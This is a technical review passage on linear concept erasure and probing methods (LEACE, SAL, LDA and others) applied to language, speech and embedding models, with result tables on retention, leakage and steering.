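The layer's position may also contribute to this result. After an early deletion, later layers can rebuild the tags from nonlinear traces, as Elazar and colleagues found with INLP. BERT has only one layer left to do this after a deletion at layer 11. Deleting a concept from one layer therefore measures both how much the model depends on it there and how well later layers can recover it.

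### Part of speech, at every layer

*Concept scrubbing* blocks this recovery by deleting the concept from every layer. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE to the first layer, apply it, pass the changed vectors to the next layer, and fit LEACE again there. They have to go in order because each deletion changes the vectors that later layers produce, so erasers fitted to the unaltered model might miss part of the concept.

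Belrose et al. scrubbed part of speech from three LLaMA models and four of EleutherAI's Pythia language models. They used about four million tokens to fit the erasers and about four million more to test the models. Software assigned the part-of-speech tags. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions at each layer.

The table shows how many bits a model needs to encode one byte of text, where lower is better. The last column is the result of predicting tokens from their overall frequency, without using the context.

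| Model | Unaltered | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 13B | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.84 | 3.26 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.64 | 0.66 | 3.57 | 4.17 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

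Deleting part-of-speech information made every model much worse, while deleting random directions did almost no harm. Belrose and colleagues take this as strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information.

The comparison with SAL shows how much the result depends on the erasure method. SAL (the COV method) and LEACE both remove all linear traces of the tags, so the extra damage from SAL must come from removing other information. Belrose and colleagues point out that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate the importance of part of speech.

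The same caution applies to some of the LEACE results. A model that had lost only part of speech could still use token frequencies, yet three of the four scrubbed Pythia models did worse than frequencies alone. The erasure must have damaged something else in them, or produced vectors unlike any that the later layers received in training. The LLaMA results are easier to interpret because all three models still did much better than the frequency baseline. The random control is also weak, since a few random directions usually carry only a small share of the variation in a high-dimensional vector.

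In early experiments, LEACE's oblique projection also made the vectors at certain layers grow until the computation failed. Unlike an orthogonal projection, an oblique one can lengthen a vector. In the example with two Gaussian clouds, LEACE turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Belrose and colleagues solved this by mixing LEACE's matrix with SAL's wherever the erasure would have increased the total variance. Any weighted average of the two matrices still erases the concept because both matrices do, and on average the mixture never changes the vectors more than SAL does.

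Part of speech is such a broad property that almost any text becomes harder to predict without it. Belrose and colleagues therefore call for tests on narrower concepts, and for checks that the model's behaviour changes in the expected way.

### How much of verbal number lies on one line

The directions that LEACE deletes can also be used to estimate where a concept lies. Naowarat and colleagues used LEACE to find the two dimensions that track word timing in HuBERT. In *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, Guerner and colleagues used it to locate verbal number, the difference between "walks" and "walk", in GPT-2 large and Llama 2. Because verbal number has only two forms, its subspace is a line.

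They measured the information on this line by its effect on the model's own word predictions instead of training a probe. Correlated features complicate this measurement. Suppose a text contains "goes" but never "go", and "walk" but never "walks". Anyone who knows which verb comes next then also knows its grammatical number, so a simple measure would still detect information about number even if an eraser deleted exactly the right direction. To avoid this, they took the part of one sentence's vector that lies on the line and combined it with the rest of a vector from another sentence, pairing the two at random.

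The scores below are shares of the information in the original vectors, so values near 1 are good.

| Measure | Verbal number, GPT-2 large | Verbal number, Llama 2 | Grammatical gender, French GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept information on the line | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Concept information absent from the rest | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| Other information kept in the rest | 1.00 | 1.05 | 0.95 |

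The line therefore holds about half of the information on verbal number, and just under a quarter remains outside it. The two shares do not add up to 1, presumably because the random combinations destroy some information. Removing the line leaves almost all other information intact.

Guerner and colleagues cannot tell whether the missing half reflects a nonlinear encoding or correlated features that made LEACE's estimate of the subspace slightly wrong. Their measure is also stricter than retention, because a probe can adapt to the vectors inside a subspace, whereas the model's output layer has to process combinations that did not occur in training.

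Even an imperfect line was enough to control the verb form. When the researchers replaced a sentence's component along the line with one from sentences of the opposite grammatical number, both models chose the verb form matching the new number nearly as often as they had originally chosen the correct form. The swap failed for French gender, and the researchers attribute this to using a smaller model with less training data.

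They also tested restaurant reviews, where the concepts were praise or criticism of the food, service, noise or ambience. The share of information on the line ranged from 0.09 to 0.97, so the result for verbal number does not hold for every two-valued concept.

Most studies of gender in speech recognisers compare error rates for women and men, which does not show what the recogniser represents. *On the Encoding of Gender in Transformer-based ASR Representations* applies amnesic probing to the layers of two recognisers to measure how much gender information linear erasure can remove and how this affects transcription. It reports that gender information is arranged in a particular way across the frames of a recording, and that the erasure experiments confirm this.

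### Cleaning embeddings before search and clustering

Sometimes a concept is unwanted only because it obscures another one. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) consider a political scientist who wants to group senators' tweets and bill summaries by topic. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and a clustering program groups vectors that lie close together. Many of the groups contain mostly tweets or mostly bill summaries, because the vectors differ more by style than by topic.

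They used LEACE to remove the source or language of the documents from the vectors of ten embedding models. For clustering, they combined bills, newspaper articles and executive orders labeled with the same 21 topics. They measured *purity*, which is high when each cluster contains documents on a single topic. With all three sources together, LEACE raised purity from 0.33 to 0.48 for GIST-small and from 0.27 to 0.41 for MiniLM. For E5-small on orders and newspapers, however, purity rose only from 0.289 to 0.290.

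In the search tests, the program received a summary of a court case and had to find the summary of the same case in another language or from another publisher. The table gives the share of searches in which the first result was correct.

| Documents | Removed concept | Embedding model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | language | E5-large | 17.5% | 82.6% |
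| Swiss cases, German and French | language | E5-base | 17.8% | 74.8% |
| Swiss cases, German and Italian | language | MiniLM | 0.3% | 2.3% |
| Swiss cases, French and Italian | language | Nomic-v2 | 96.8% | 97.9% |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Wikipedia | publisher | E5-base | 18.8% | 34.1% |
| US cases, LexisNexis and Oyez | publisher | GIST-large | 78.7% | 83.4% |

The E5 models evidently represented a case's content similarly in both languages, but the distance between the languages hid this. Removing that distance cannot align languages that a model represents in unrelated ways, which is probably why MiniLM still performed poorly.

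Gains were largest when the unwanted concept accounted for much of the variation. In the German and French summaries, the first principal component separated the two languages almost perfectly, and the clusters merged after LEACE. Across the search tests, the share of variance along the first component correlated with the improvement at 0.79. A similarity score adds up contributions from every direction, so a direction with a large spread can dominate it, as differences in voice did in the ABX tests on speech.

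Fan and colleagues also tried deleting principal components directly, but this helped less consistently and badly damaged the vectors for other tasks. LEACE erasers fitted to bills and newspapers, or to court summaries, left average scores on unrelated search and text similarity benchmarks about the same. An eraser for two sources deletes only one direction, which helps explain why it does so little harm.

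The method needs a label for every document in the fitting data and enough documents per label. It did not improve search among English news articles from dozens of outlets, many of which contributed only a handful of articles. Fan and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing language information gave mixed results in multilingual search. This may be because ordinary searches match a short query to a long document, while the tests by Fan and colleagues match documents of the same kind.

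This explanation of why LEACE works assumes that content and source are uncorrelated. Summaries of the same court cases nearly meet this assumption, because both sources cover the same events. If one newspaper wrote mainly about sport and another mainly about finance, erasing information about the source would also erase some information about the topic.

### Nonlinear traces survive

LEACE's guarantee does not extend to nonlinear classifiers. He et al. tested both linear and nonlinear classifiers on photographs of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes, with one attribute in each pair as the task and the other as the concept to remove. They scored classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 means guessing. After LEACE, linear classifiers averaged between 0.54 and 0.55 on new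 photographs, but small neural networks still averaged between 0.86 and 0.90. These are vision models, but the earlier results for INLP and SAL on word vectors were similar.

Belrose and colleagues note that a second classifier trained on a linear task classifier's output probabilities may also recover the erased concept, because those probabilities are nonlinear functions of the vectors.

One response is to make the classes' whole distributions match instead of only their averages. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) takes this approach, called density matching.

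Belrose and colleagues suspect that nobody can block every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless they know in detail how the data arose. Erasers built for one kind of nonlinearity have not worked well against others, and a model could in principle encode a concept so that it is as hard to detect as the content of an encrypted message. In a deep network, scrubbing offers partial protection because if one layer turns a nonlinear trace of the concept into a linear one, the eraser at the next layer removes it.

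### When the concept and the task overlap

LEACE minimises the total change to the vectors without taking into account the task they will later be used for. If gender and profession are correlated in the data, erasing gender also weakens the evidence in the vectors for professions such as "nurse".

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds a second condition to LEACE. The resulting method, SPLINCE, still removes all covariance between the vectors and the concept, but also leaves their covariance with the task label unchanged. Among the projections that meet both conditions, it uses the one that changes the vectors least.

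In the example with two Gaussian clouds, suppose a task label shifts the vectors by (0, 1). LEACE turns (x₁, x₂) into (x₂, x₂), so the shift becomes (1, 1). SPLINCE turns (x₁, x₂) into (0, x₂), which preserves the shift but changes the vectors more on average. If the task label instead shifted the vectors along the same line as the concept, no projection could both erase the concept and preserve the shift.

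SPLINCE has an advantage over LEACE only if the task classifier stays fixed or its training penalises large weights. In the example, both methods leave only x₂, so a new linear classifier would make the same predictions with both. In general, the two methods delete the same directions and differ only in how they arrange what is left, so linear classifiers trained to the optimum without a penalty on their weights are equally good after either method. He and colleagues confirmed this on chest X-rays, where the AUROC of retrained linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between the two methods.

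Another approach is to transform the vectors before erasing a concept. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* uses LEACE to measure the interference between two concepts, trains a transformation to reduce it, and then applies an existing eraser to the transformed vectors. Accuracy for the worst-served group rose by an average of 21.89 points, with about the same leakage. The transformation also changes the vectors, so LEACE's guarantee of a minimal change no longer applies to the whole procedure.

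### Erased overall, readable within each profession

He and colleagues show that a correlation between concept and task causes a deeper conflict. Suppose that 80 of 100 nurses are women and 80 of 100 surgeons are men, and that a linear score is 1 for every nurse and 0 for every surgeon. Within each profession, the score gives no information about gender. But women average 0.8 and men 0.2, because most of the women are nurses and most of the men are surgeons. Erasing gender from the whole dataset requires making these averages equal, for example by subtracting 0.3 from every woman's score and adding 0.3 to every man's.

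| Group | People | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Female nurses | 80 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Male nurses | 20 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Female surgeons | 20 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Male surgeons | 80 | 0 | 0.3 |

Both genders now average 0.5. But anyone who knows that a person is a nurse can read their gender from the score, which was impossible before. The task has also become harder, because the difference between a female nurse and a male surgeon has shrunk from 1 to 0.4, and such pairs make up 64 percent of all nurse-surgeon pairs.

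He et al. prove that this conflict is unavoidable when concept and task are correlated. If the concept is not linearly readable from the vectors overall, but the task's classes still have different average vectors, the concept remains linearly readable within at least one class. SPLINCE deliberately keeps the task's covariance, so it necessarily has this problem.

The same effect probably explains why refitting the profession classifier on BERT's vectors brought back much of the gap between women and men. The gap is measured within each profession, while LEACE equalises the average vectors for women and men over all professions.

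The researchers studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept to remove was the presence of a chest tube, which shows that the patient has been treated. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. The researchers propose *task-conditional LEACE*, which removes the differences between images with and without a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. It requires the diagnosis and tube labels only for fitting.

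| AUROC | Original vectors | LEACE | Task-conditional LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, linear classifier | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Tube within a diagnosis, better of linear and neural | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE greatly weakened the linear classifier for collapsed lungs, and the tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The task-conditional version avoided about three-quarters of that loss and hid the tube within each diagnosis about as well as LEACE did. It does not remove what the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube, so a linear classifier can still predict the tube over all patients. Preventing that requires ordinary LEACE.

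He and colleagues also tested an earlier method that, like oracle LEACE, predicts the vectors from the concept labels and subtracts the prediction. This method made the tube easier for a neural network to detect within a diagnosis than in the original vectors, raising AUROC by 0.066 to 0.142. This can happen because subtracting the overall difference between two groups can create a difference where there was none, as in the table of nurses and surgeons.

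The advantage of the task-conditional version depends on a strong correlation between concept and task. Over all 85 pairs of face attributes, most of them weakly correlated, it did not reduce the linear classifiers' losses by a statistically significant amount after correction for multiple tests. It helped clearly only in the most strongly correlated third of the pairs. Its estimates can also be unreliable when a combination of labels is rare. Only about 100 of the X-rays used for fitting showed a tube without a collapsed lung, and the erasure worked least well for patients without a collapsed lung.

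## The five estimators compared on the same BERT and HuBERT data

The studies described so far differ in their models, concepts and purposes as well as in their estimators, so comparing their results does not show which estimator to prefer. Naowarat and colleagues applied all five to the same vectors and scored each subspace on retention, leakage, purity and interference. LEACE scored best overall, but no method found a small subspace that contained all the speaker information, and LEACE's guarantee did not hold on new data.

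### Separate data for the subspace, the probes and the test

The text experiments used BERT's vectors for biographies labelled with two genders and 28 professions. The speech experiments used HuBERT's vectors for audiobook recordings labelled with 39 phones and 40 speakers. Naowarat and colleagues took these speech vectors from layer 11, which earlier work had found best for phonetic tasks. As in the gender example from the first section, the standard setup used separate sets of data to fit the subspace, train the probes and test them.

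For speech, the first set was five hours of audio from 40 people. The other two sets came from 40 other people. 70 percent of each person's frames (240 minutes) went to training the probes and the remaining 30 percent (100 minutes) to testing. All three sets have the same 39 phones, but the estimators were fit without any audio from the test speakers. To score well, a speaker subspace therefore has to capture how voices differ in general, while a phone subspace only has to work for the same phones in new voices.

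As a baseline, Naowarat and colleagues also scored random subspaces, averaging the results over five. The baseline shows how much a probe can find in a small subspace chosen without regard to the concept.

### Gender looks separate from profession, but profession does not look separate from gender

All figures in the tables are percentages. The "ideal" rows give the reference points from the first section, which are the accuracy or error rate of either a probe on the full vectors or a constant guess. High values are good for retention and purity, and low values are good for leakage and interference.

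| Subspace | Estimator | Retention | Purity | Leakage | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | random | 60.3 | 70.0 | 99.1 | 25.3 |
| Gender | MLR | 99.3 | 70.0 | 98.7 | 25.5 |
| Gender | LDA | 99.3 | 70.0 | 99.0 | 25.3 |
| Gender | CPCA | 99.2 | 68.3 | 58.2 | 30.5 |
| Gender | COV | 99.1 | 70.0 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Gender | LEACE | 99.3 | 70.0 | 58.6 | 26.5 |
| Gender | ideal | 99.1 | 70.0 | 53.5 | 25.3 |
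| Profession | random | 53.4 | 4.6 | 74.3 | 0.9 |
| Profession | MLR | 77.7 | 13.5 | 63.8 | 0.8 |
| Profession | LDA | 76.0 | 26.6 | 63.0 | 0.8 |
| Profession | CPCA | 72.2 | 0.8 | 29.8 | 14.8 |
| Profession | COV | 72.0 | 0.8 | 30.0 | 15.2 |
| Profession | LEACE | 76.0 | 26.6 | 30.0 | 15.1 |
| Profession | ideal | 74.7 | 46.5 | 30.0 | 0.9 |

For gender, retention is almost the same for all five estimators, so leakage is the better basis for choosing between them. Removing the MLR or LDA direction affects a new gender probe about as little as removing a random direction. Removing the subspace found by any of the other three lowers the probe's accuracy to about 58 percent, close to that of always guessing the same gender.

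CPCA should match COV here, but its subspace interferes slightly more with profession, probably because the CPCA formula omits the centring step. Without centring, the gender subspace gains a second dimension.

For profession, retention for MLR and LDA is higher than accuracy on the full vectors. Naowarat and colleagues explain that a probe with 28 inputs generalises better to the test set than one with 768.

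The measured overlap between gender and profession depends on which concept's subspace is tested. A probe inside the gender subspace cannot predict profession, and removing that subspace raises the profession error by only about one percentage point. But a probe inside the CPCA or COV profession subspace predicts gender with 99.2 percent accuracy, compared with 95.4 percent in a random subspace. Removing the COV or LEACE profession subspace raises the gender error from 0.9 to about 15 percent.

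Naowarat and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of dimensions, and the random baseline supports this explanation. Even a random line has the highest possible purity, so the high purity of the gender subspace is not evidence about BERT.

Purity and interference can also give conflicting results for the same subspace, as they do for the MLR profession subspace. A probe inside this subspace predicts gender with 86.5 percent accuracy, yet removing the subspace does not make gender harder to predict from the rest of the vector. BERT must therefore encode gender redundantly, both inside this subspace and outside it.

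Part of the overlap may come from a correlation between gender and profession in the biographies rather than from BERT. Fitting the subspace to a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each profession would show how much of the interference remains.

### Phones have a compact subspace and speakers do not

| Subspace | Estimator | Retention | Purity | Leakage | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
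| Phones | random | 57.9 | 92.5 | 87.6 | 22.5 |
| Phones | MLR | 87.0 | 93.1 | 85.6 | 22.6 |
| Phones | LDA | 82.5 | 94.6 | 86.0 | 22.0 |
| Phones | CPCA | 76.6 | 94.6 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Phones | COV | 76.6 | 94.8 | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| Phones | LEACE | 82.6 | 94.3 | 29.6 | 21.2 |
| Phones | ideal | 87.8 | 97.3 | 7.8 | 20.1 |
| Speakers | random | 7.5 | 42.3 | 77.4 | 12.4 |
| Speakers | MLR | 47.3 | 73.8 | 63.0 | 12.4 |
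| Speakers | LDA | 48.8 | 88.3 | 63.6 | 12.4 |
| Speakers | CPCA | 18.1 | 38.7 | 54.3 | 12.5 |
| Speakers | COV | 18.0 | 39.4 | 54.4 | 12.5 |
| Speakers | LEACE | 48.9 | 88.3 | 54.4 | 12.5 |
| Speakers | ideal | 79.9 | 92.2 | 2.7 | 12.2 |

Phone accuracy is 87.0 percent in the MLR phone subspace, compared with 87.8 percent on the full vectors. But removing the subspace lowers the accuracy of a new phone probe only to 85.6 percent, two points below the result of removing random directions, so almost all of the phone information is also available outside it. LEACE retains about four points less than MLR, but removing its subspace lowers a new probe's accuracy to 29.6 percent.

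Deleting the LEACE phone subspace raised the speaker error from 20.1 to 21.2 percent, a smaller increase than deleting a random subspace caused. The earlier phone and speaker studies did not include this test. Deleting the speaker subspace likewise had almost no effect on phone classification, whichever estimator was used.

The estimators differ most in how well they find speakers. CPCA and COV retain only 18 percent speaker accuracy, while LDA and LEACE retain about 49 percent and let much less phone information into the subspace. Phones account for much of the variation between frames, and this variation acts as noise along the directions in which speakers' averages differ. LDA and LEACE use the covariance to cancel some of this noise, just as the classifier in the example with two numbers subtracted x₂. This probably explains both why speakers are easier to tell apart in their subspaces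 and why phones are harder to predict.

Information about phones is also spread more widely through the vectors than information about speakers. On a scale where 0 percent is the accuracy of a constant guess and 100 percent is the accuracy on the full vectors, the random baseline scores 63 percent for phones and 6 percent for speakers. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that phonetic information is the more salient of the two. They chose a layer known for phonetic tasks, which could have contributed to this difference.

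To check whether the other results depended on the layer, they repeated the analysis with LEACE on every HuBERT layer. Phone retention was close to ideal throughout and highest in the deeper layers, while phone leakage changed little. Speaker retention was much higher in the early layers, but so was speaker leakage. With 40 speakers to learn from, LEACE found no subspace in any layer that contained most of the speaker information and left little outside it. Interference was close to ideal in every layer.

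### LEACE matches LDA inside the subspace and COV outside it

As expected from the earlier derivation, LEACE scores nearly the same as LDA on retention and purity, and nearly the same as COV on leakage and interference. Across the four concepts in the tables, these differences are at most 0.3 points for LDA and 0.1 points for COV.

LEACE measures the concept along the discriminant directions, as LDA does, and removes the mean-difference directions, as COV does. This is true for any data the probe receives, so LEACE and COV also leak equally on new speakers. Probe training can cause small differences.

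LEACE's formula combines two existing methods, giving it the retention of one and the leakage of the other, which makes its overall lead less surprising. LDA is almost as good if the only goal is to predict a concept from a small subspace. If the only goal is to remove the concept, COV has the same leakage as LEACE but changes the vectors more.

None of the four measures captures the size of that change. Interference is measured with a new probe trained after the removal, and this probe can adapt to however the projection has rearranged the vectors. That is why COV and LEACE have nearly the same interference here, while SAL did far more damage than LEACE to LLaMA and Pythia, whose later layers could not adapt. Similar interference here does not mean that COV and LEACE are equally safe to use inside a running model.

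MLR matches LDA less closely. It retains 4.5 points more phone accuracy, but its profession and speaker subspaces are about 13 to 15 points less pure. The derivation equates the two only for Gaussian classes with the same covariance, and HuBERT's phones and BERT's professions evidently don't meet that condition. Naowarat and colleagues group MLR with LDA as probing-based estimators, and CPCA, COV and LEACE as variance-based ones. This grouping predicts leakage well but not retention or purity, on which LEACE is closer to LDA.

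### After BERT learns to predict professions

Naowarat and colleagues repeated the text experiments on a BERT model fine-tuned to predict professions from biographies, averaging the results over five training runs.

| Estimator | Gender retention | Gender leakage | Gender purity | Profession retention | Profession leakage | Profession purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| random | 55.3 | 96.1 | 62.3 | 84.1 | 84.2 | 18.2 |
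| MLR | 96.9 | 92.7 | 69.9 | 84.7 | 84.1 | 12.9 |
| LDA | 95.9 | 94.1 | 70.1 | 84.4 | 84.2 | 36.9 |
| CPCA | 73.6 | 66.6 | 48.7 | 84.5 | 37.9 | 10.8 |
| COV | 72.9 | 67.8 | 54.1 | 84.5 | 37.9 | 11.1 |
| LEACE | 95.9 | 68.5 | 70.1 | 84.4 | 38.0 | 36.9 |
| ideal | 96.1 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 84.1 | 30.0 | 46.5 |

In the original BERT, COV retained gender almost as well as LEACE. After fine-tuning, COV's gender retention fell from 99.1 to 72.9 percent, while LEACE's was still 95.9 percent. Fine-tuning made profession so prominent in the vectors that their positions along the line between the two gender averages vary a lot with profession. From that position alone, a probe can predict which of the 28 professions a person has with 45.9 percent accuracy, compared with 30 percent for a constant guess. LEACE corrects for this variation, and a probe in its gender subspace predicts profession no better than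 a constant guess.

A researcher who tested COV only on the original BERT could therefore conclude that the correction makes no difference to gender. Its effect depends on how much unrelated variation lies along the line between the averages, and training can change that amount even when the concept and the data stay the same.

The random baseline is an even stronger reason to be cautious about retention. In the fine-tuned model, profession retention in a random subspace is 84.1 percent, the same as on the full vectors. Because even an estimator that ignored the labels would have nearly ideal retention there, as all five do, only leakage shows which subspaces matter for removing profession.

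LEACE's leakage also rises after fine-tuning, from 58.6 to 68.5 percent for gender and from 30.0 to 38.0 percent for profession. Naowarat and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made the representations more redundant. LEACE still matches LDA exactly on retention and purity, and its leakage is within 0.7 points of COV's. LEACE differs most from COV in the interference of the profession subspace, at 13.8 percent compared with 15.0.

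### Why the guarantee does not extend to new data

LEACE equalises the class averages only for the data used to fit it, and in new data the averages fall in slightly different places.

The example with two Gaussian clouds shows how such small errors can matter. Suppose the class averages were (1, 0) and (−1, 0) in the fitting data but are (1, 0.1) and (−1, −0.1) in new data. LEACE still leaves only x₂, which now averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other. Since x₂ has a standard deviation of 1, the best linear classifier is right 54 percent of the time. But small differences can add up in a vector with hundreds of dimensions. If 100 uncorrelated directions each had a difference of this size, a probe that combined them would be right 84 percent of the time.

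How much remains varies greatly between concepts. To compare them, one can again rescale each leakage score so that 0 percent is the accuracy of a constant guess and 100 percent is the accuracy on the full vectors.

| Concept | LEACE leakage | Constant guess | Full vectors | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profession | 30.0 | 30.0 | 74.7 | 0% |
| Gender | 58.6 | 53.5 | 99.1 | 11% |
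| Phones | 29.6 | 7.8 | 87.8 | 27% |
| Speakers | 54.4 | 2.7 | 79.9 | 67% |

The raw scores for gender and speakers look similar, but LEACE removes most of the information about gender and less than half of the information about speakers. Some information about phones remains after LEACE, even though both datasets have the same 39 classes. One likely cause is that the datasets have different speakers, who will pronounce each phone slightly differently on average.

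Speakers are the hardest case because the test speakers are not the ones used to fit LEACE. LEACE equalises the averages of 40 people, but the voices of 40 other people can differ in ways that the first group's did not.

To test this explanation, Naowarat and colleagues fitted LEACE to the recordings they used to train the probes, so that both had the same speakers. Leakage fell to 2.7 percent, the level of a constant guess, and the other scores also came close to ideal. The researchers treat this as deliberate overfitting.

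The low leakage in that case is weak evidence about the test frames. The theorem in *LEACE* implies that if a probe's training vectors have equal class averages, the best it can learn is a constant guess, which it will repeat on any later frames. The test frames could still differ in ways that another probe would detect. An evaluation of an eraser therefore needs new data for training the probe, not just for testing it. Fitting the eraser and the probe to the same examples can confirm that the algebra works, but it cannot show how well the eraser would protect people whose data it has never processed.

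### More speakers, and more dimensions

If 40 speakers are too few to represent how voices differ, fitting LEACE to more speakers should help. Naowarat and colleagues used recordings of 1,172 speakers and varied the number of dimensions in the subspace, keeping the probes and test recordings the same.

| Speakers used for fitting | Dimensions | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
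| 40 | 40 | 48.9 | 54.4 | 88.3 | 12.5 |
| 1,172 | 40 | 60.9 | 39.7 | 89.0 | 12.4 |
| 1,172 | 100 | 70.2 | 23.8 | 83.9 | 12.6 |
| 1,172 | 200 | 73.8 | 15.4 | 73.5 | 13.2 |
| 1,172 | 300 | 75.6 | 11.3 | 60.5 | 14.0 |
| 1,172 | 400 | 76.7 | 8.7 | 44.9 | 15.2 |
| 1,172 | 500 | 77.4 | 6.9 | 30.2 | 17.1 |
| 1,172 | 700 | 79.0 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 36.6 |
| 1,172 | 768 | 80.0 | 2.7 | 12.2 | 92.1 |

At 40 dimensions, the larger group lowers leakage from 54.4 to 39.7 percent and raises retention by 12 points. The larger group also has far more audio, so some of the improvement could come from more precise averages rather than a wider range of voices. A probe can still identify a new speaker from one frame about two times in five, so more data alone does not solve the problem.

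Adding dimensions lowers leakage much further but also lowers purity. At 500 dimensions, leakage is 6.9 percent, but purity has fallen from 89.0 to 30.2 percent, so a phone probe in the "speaker" subspace is right about 70 percent of the time. Some decline in purity is inevitable as a subspace grows to fill two-thirds of the space. The LEACE dimensions still contain fairly little phone information compared with random directions. Phone error in 400 of them is 44.9 percent, about the same as in the much smaller random subspace of the previous experiment.

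Removing 500 dimensions raises the phone error from 12.2 to 17.1 percent, an increase of two-fifths. Naowarat and colleagues describe interference as low up to this point, and it is low compared with the 92 percent error of a constant guess. Removing 200 dimensions may be a better compromise for an application that needs accurate phone recognition. It adds only one percentage point to the phone error and reduces speaker accuracy from about 80 to 15.4 percent, which is still nearly six times the accuracy of a constant guess. Naowarat and colleagues conclude that removing all linear speaker information would harm phone recognition.

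LEACE could not avoid this trade-off by erasing its full set of directions. The averages of 1,172 speakers can differ along all 768 dimensions, in which case making them equal would require deleting the whole vector. Erasing only the leading directions preserves the rest of the vector but loses LEACE's guarantee, even for the speakers used in fitting.

The problem probably affects any concept whose classes have no fixed list. Naowarat and colleagues give faces and languages as examples. A subspace fitted to 88 languages, as in the XLM-R study, may not capture what distinguishes an 89th. Part of speech is different because a corpus uses the same tags for new sentences as for old ones. Hernandez and Andreas could also capture it in fewer dimensions than there are tags.

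### How far the comparison reaches

Naowarat and colleagues expect their ranking of the estimators to hold more widely because it was much the same on text and speech, in two very different models. The derivation also supports this, since the equalities between LEACE, LDA and COV do not depend on the model. The findings about particular concepts have much less support because they cover only four concepts, each in one kind of model. Another speech model might, for example, represent speakers in fewer dimensions than HuBERT does.

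All the probes are linear, so a neural network might find more of the concept after removal than the leakage scores indicate, as it did in the earlier tests of INLP, SAL and LEACE. Similarly, a nonlinear probe might predict phones from a speaker subspace that is pure by the linear measure. The framework would also work with nonlinear probes, and with regression in place of classification for continuous properties such as pitch.

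The scores also depend on how many classes a concept has and how well the full vectors represent it. Rescaling them between the accuracy of a constant guess and that of the full vectors makes them easier to compare, but Naowarat and colleagues warn that some differences in scale remain. They add that a subspace with poor retention often scores well on leakage, purity or interference only because the representations contain little information about the concept.

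Purity and interference compare only two concepts at a time. A speaker subspace that contains no information about phones might still contain a lot about loudness or the recording equipment. Separate subspaces also don't guarantee separate effects. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2026) reports that changing a model along one feature often affected many concepts, even when the features barely interacted.

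### Earlier conclusions that relied on one estimator

The claim by Liu and colleagues that one can delete speaker information and keep phone information holds up well. Results from a different model, all five estimators and deletion in both directions now support it. Their use of CPCA to describe the speaker subspace is less well supported, since the subspace it finds in HuBERT contains slightly more phone information than random directions do. LDA or LEACE would have been a better choice for describing voices.

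The probe and LDA studies of text by Hernandez and Andreas, Chang and colleagues, and Park and colleagues have a different weakness, because they did not measure leakage. In HuBERT and BERT, the subspaces from MLR and LDA left most of the concept outside. The earlier results can still show, for example, that a few dimensions are enough to predict part of speech. But the nesting of the part-of-speech subspaces, or the angles between them, might look different if another method found subspaces with equal retention. This is a reason to repeat those analyses, but it does not refute them, because Naowarat and colleagues did not test part of speech, languages or WordNet categories.

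The estimators can agree. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) estimates one vector for each task that a transformer infers from its input. Class averages and diagonal LDA gave almost the same directions, with cosines of at least 0.94, and led to the same results. But diagonal LDA only rescales each coordinate by its spread within the classes and ignores how the coordinates vary together. In the example with two Gaussian clouds, it would return (1, 0), as the class averages do, while full LDA returns (1, −1). The agreement between class averages and diagonal LDA therefore does not show that full LDA would agree as well.

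*Deep Speech Representations Track Word Timing along a Low-Dimensional Circular Trajectory*, a later study of HuBERT, cites this comparison as its reason for trying LEACE as an alternative to CPCA.

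## Which direction changes a language model's behaviour

Naowarat and colleagues compared how well the five estimators find and remove a concept, but they did not test steering, which means pushing a model's representations along the estimated directions to change its output. The usual method adds a multiple of one direction to the vectors at a chosen layer and lets the later layers run as normal. For a concept with two labels, the main candidates are the mean difference, which COV and centred CPCA return, and the discriminant direction, which LDA returns and a logistic-regression probe approximates. The mean difference steers better in most direct comparisons, though the margin varies widely, and the probe direction steers better in a few.

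### Two directions and four ways to read a vector

Steering affects the output only through the later layers, and researchers rarely know how those layers read the concept. In the example with two Gaussian clouds, suppose a later layer computes a score for "plus" from x₁ and x₂. The table lists four possible scores and how much each changes after a step of length 1. All four predict the class better than a constant guess.

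| Score the model computes | Accuracy of the score | Step along the mean difference, (1, 0) | Step along the discriminant direction, (0.71, −0.71) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 84.1% | +1 | +1.41 |
| x₁ | 76.0% | +1 | +0.71 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 67.3% | +1 | 0 |
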